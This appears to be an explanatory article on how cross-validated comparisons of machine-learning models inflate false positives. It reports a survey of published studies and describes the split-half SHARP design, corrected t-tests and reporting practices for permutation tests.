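Swapping the two models' predictions case by case doesn't help under cross-validation. With 1,000 cases there are 1,000 differences, but they aren't independent, because those in one fold come from the same pair of trained models and their errors tend to be correlated. On one dataset, Zeng and colleagues found that a paired t-test had a false positive rate of 38% on single cases and 24% on fold averages. Case-by-case swapping is valid with one fixed split into training and test data, because the test cases are then independent. But the result applies only to those two trained models, and another split might reverse it.

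Statisticians have long known that cross-validation results depend on one another. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, cites Dietterich's 1998 finding that t-tests on these results reject the null hypothesis far too often. In its example, ten rounds of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 differences that could be mistaken for 100 independent observations.

### A survey of 210 studies

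Zeng and colleagues measured how often researchers wrongly treat folds as independent when comparing models. They searched PubMed for papers from June 2020 to June 2025 in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, and found 1,875 that compared the performance of models. Of these, 1,008 had no clear statistical test or confidence interval for the comparison. Most of the rest didn't use scores from separate folds or didn't describe the procedure well enough to judge, and 54 gave only confidence intervals. Of the 210 studies that remained, 204 (97%) used a test that treats the folds as independent. The team says some of its own earlier papers made the same mistake.

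The share of invalid tests was about as high in journals with strict statistical policies and in papers that published their code. But only six studies accounted for the dependence, so comparisons between groups of papers could have detected only very large differences. Neuroscience had the lowest share, at 84%, which is probably 21 of 25 papers.

The two most common tests in the survey were the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. In the team's simulations, the t-test gave 19% false positives, rising to 77% with 30 repeats, and the Wilcoxon test gave similar rates. A correlation of 0.1 between all the differences would give about 15% and 74% for the t-test, so weak dependence is enough to explain most of the excess false positives. The paired permutation test also gave too many false positives. It uses the same differences in nearly the same way as the t-test, so its rate should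 be close to 19%.

### The split-half alternative

Ordinary cross-validation can't separate the variance of the differences from their correlation, as the noise simulations showed. Zeng and colleagues propose a design that can, called SHARP (for "split-half repeated"):

1. Divide the cases at random into two halves.
2. Run the full cross-validation of both models separately inside each half, and average the differences. This gives one number per half.
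3. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times.

The two numbers from one division share no cases, so they are independent, and the gap between them shows how much such a number varies. Numbers from different divisions do share cases, and comparing them shows how strong the correlation is. If one number has variance σ², numbers from different divisions have correlation ρ, and there are J divisions, the overall average has variance

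σ² × [1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Two random halves of the same data share about half their cases, so ρ might be near 0.5. The variance would then not fall below about σ²/2 however large J is, as it should, because repeating the division adds no data.

In the simulations, the method kept false positives at about 5% and detected real differences more often than the other tests that reliably kept them at that level. However, each model trains on half as much data as usual. With 100 cases and five folds, that means 40 cases instead of 80. If one algorithm needs more data to perform well, the test may favour the other, even though the researcher will eventually train on all the data. Zeng and colleagues had to leave out their smallest sample of digit images because, after the split, 100 images were too few to put all ten digits in every test set.

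For small samples, they suggest the corrected resampled t-test, which assumes that the correlation equals the share of cases in each test fold. This assumption is a guess, and in one set of simulations with ten folds, the test produced too many false positives in 44% of scenarios.

### An invalid test doesn't make a finding false

Zeng and colleagues stress that cross-validated scores can still be good estimates when their p-value is wrong, and that a large enough difference remains significant under a stricter test.

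Readers can often check this themselves, because the corrected t-test uses the same numbers as the ordinary one. For one round of ten-fold cross-validation, the correction divides the t-value by about 1.45. A t-value of 5 becomes 3.4, and p goes from 0.0007 to about 0.007. A t-value of 2.5 becomes 1.7, and p goes from 0.03 to 0.12. For 30 rounds, the divisor is about 5.9, so a t-value of 5 becomes 0.85, which is no longer statistically significant.

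The survey can't show how many published findings are false, since that depends on how often the compared models are really equally good. Suppose researchers make 1,000 comparisons using a test with a 19% false positive rate. The test will produce about 19 false findings if the models are equally good in 100 of those comparisons, and about 171 if they are equally good in 900.

The 97% also describes only the papers that were clear enough to classify, about one in nine of those that compared models, and the figure for the rest could be higher or lower. The survey covers only comparisons between models, so it doesn't show how often tests against chance contain errors such as shuffling labels between individual recordings when each label belongs to a person.

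### What a paper has to report

To judge a p-value, a reader must be able to reconstruct the null distribution behind it, and "permutation test, p < 0.05" does not give enough information to do that. Authors who follow the REFORMS checklist, published by Princeton University, explain how they calculated their uncertainty estimates, justify their choice of statistical test and check its assumptions.

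- **The unit and the restrictions.** Did the researchers shuffle single trials, runs, or people, and did they shuffle only within groups? In the melody study this decides whether place in the song can explain the result.
- **Which labels moved.** Johri and colleagues say that they permuted the group labels, but not whether these were the labels of the training group or of the new people. The numbers suggest the new people. With fixed predictions for 13 habitual and 23 goal-directed people, shuffled AUROCs have a standard deviation of about 0.10, so 0.67 gives a one-sided p near 0.05. A two-sided test would give about 0.10, so a paper should state that choice too.
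- **What the researchers reran.** This includes feature selection, tuning and the division into folds. Keeping the folds while shuffling the labels unbalances the classes, as in Alve's early analysis. Rosenblatt and colleagues note that shuffling the scans instead leaves each label in its fold, so the balance survives.
- **The number of shuffles and the formula.** The melody team counted only shuffled runs that beat the real score, without ties and without the added 1. With 200 shuffles and about 141 test notes, this could raise one patient's false-positive rate from 5% to about 7%. Chen and colleagues report p < 0.001 in four brain areas after 1,000 shuffles. Correcting for four areas would make the smallest possible value about 0.004, so those p-values must be uncorrected or rest on a p of zero.
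- **How the researchers combined participants.** Chen and colleagues averaged 20 null distributions into one. If they averaged the first shuffle of all 20 people, then the second, and so on, the 5% threshold would be near 51.5% for about 144 trials each. If they sorted each person's values first, it would be near 57%.
- **The score itself, with the average and spread of the shuffled scores.** Readers need these to spot a biased pipeline.

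A paper that compares two models should report the number of folds and repeats, the name of the test, and the values it was run on. Zeng and colleagues give the example of five-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times, where the test could be run on 500 fold differences or on 100 averages, one per repeat. The corrected t-test gives too many false positives when it is run on the averages.

All this fits in a short paragraph, such as this one for an imaginary study of 40 people: "We shuffled the diagnoses between participants 999 times, keeping each person's recordings together. After each shuffle we drew new stratified folds and repeated feature selection, tuning and training. The real AUROC was 0.73. The shuffled scores averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.09, and four of them were at least 0.73, so the one-sided p was (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005."
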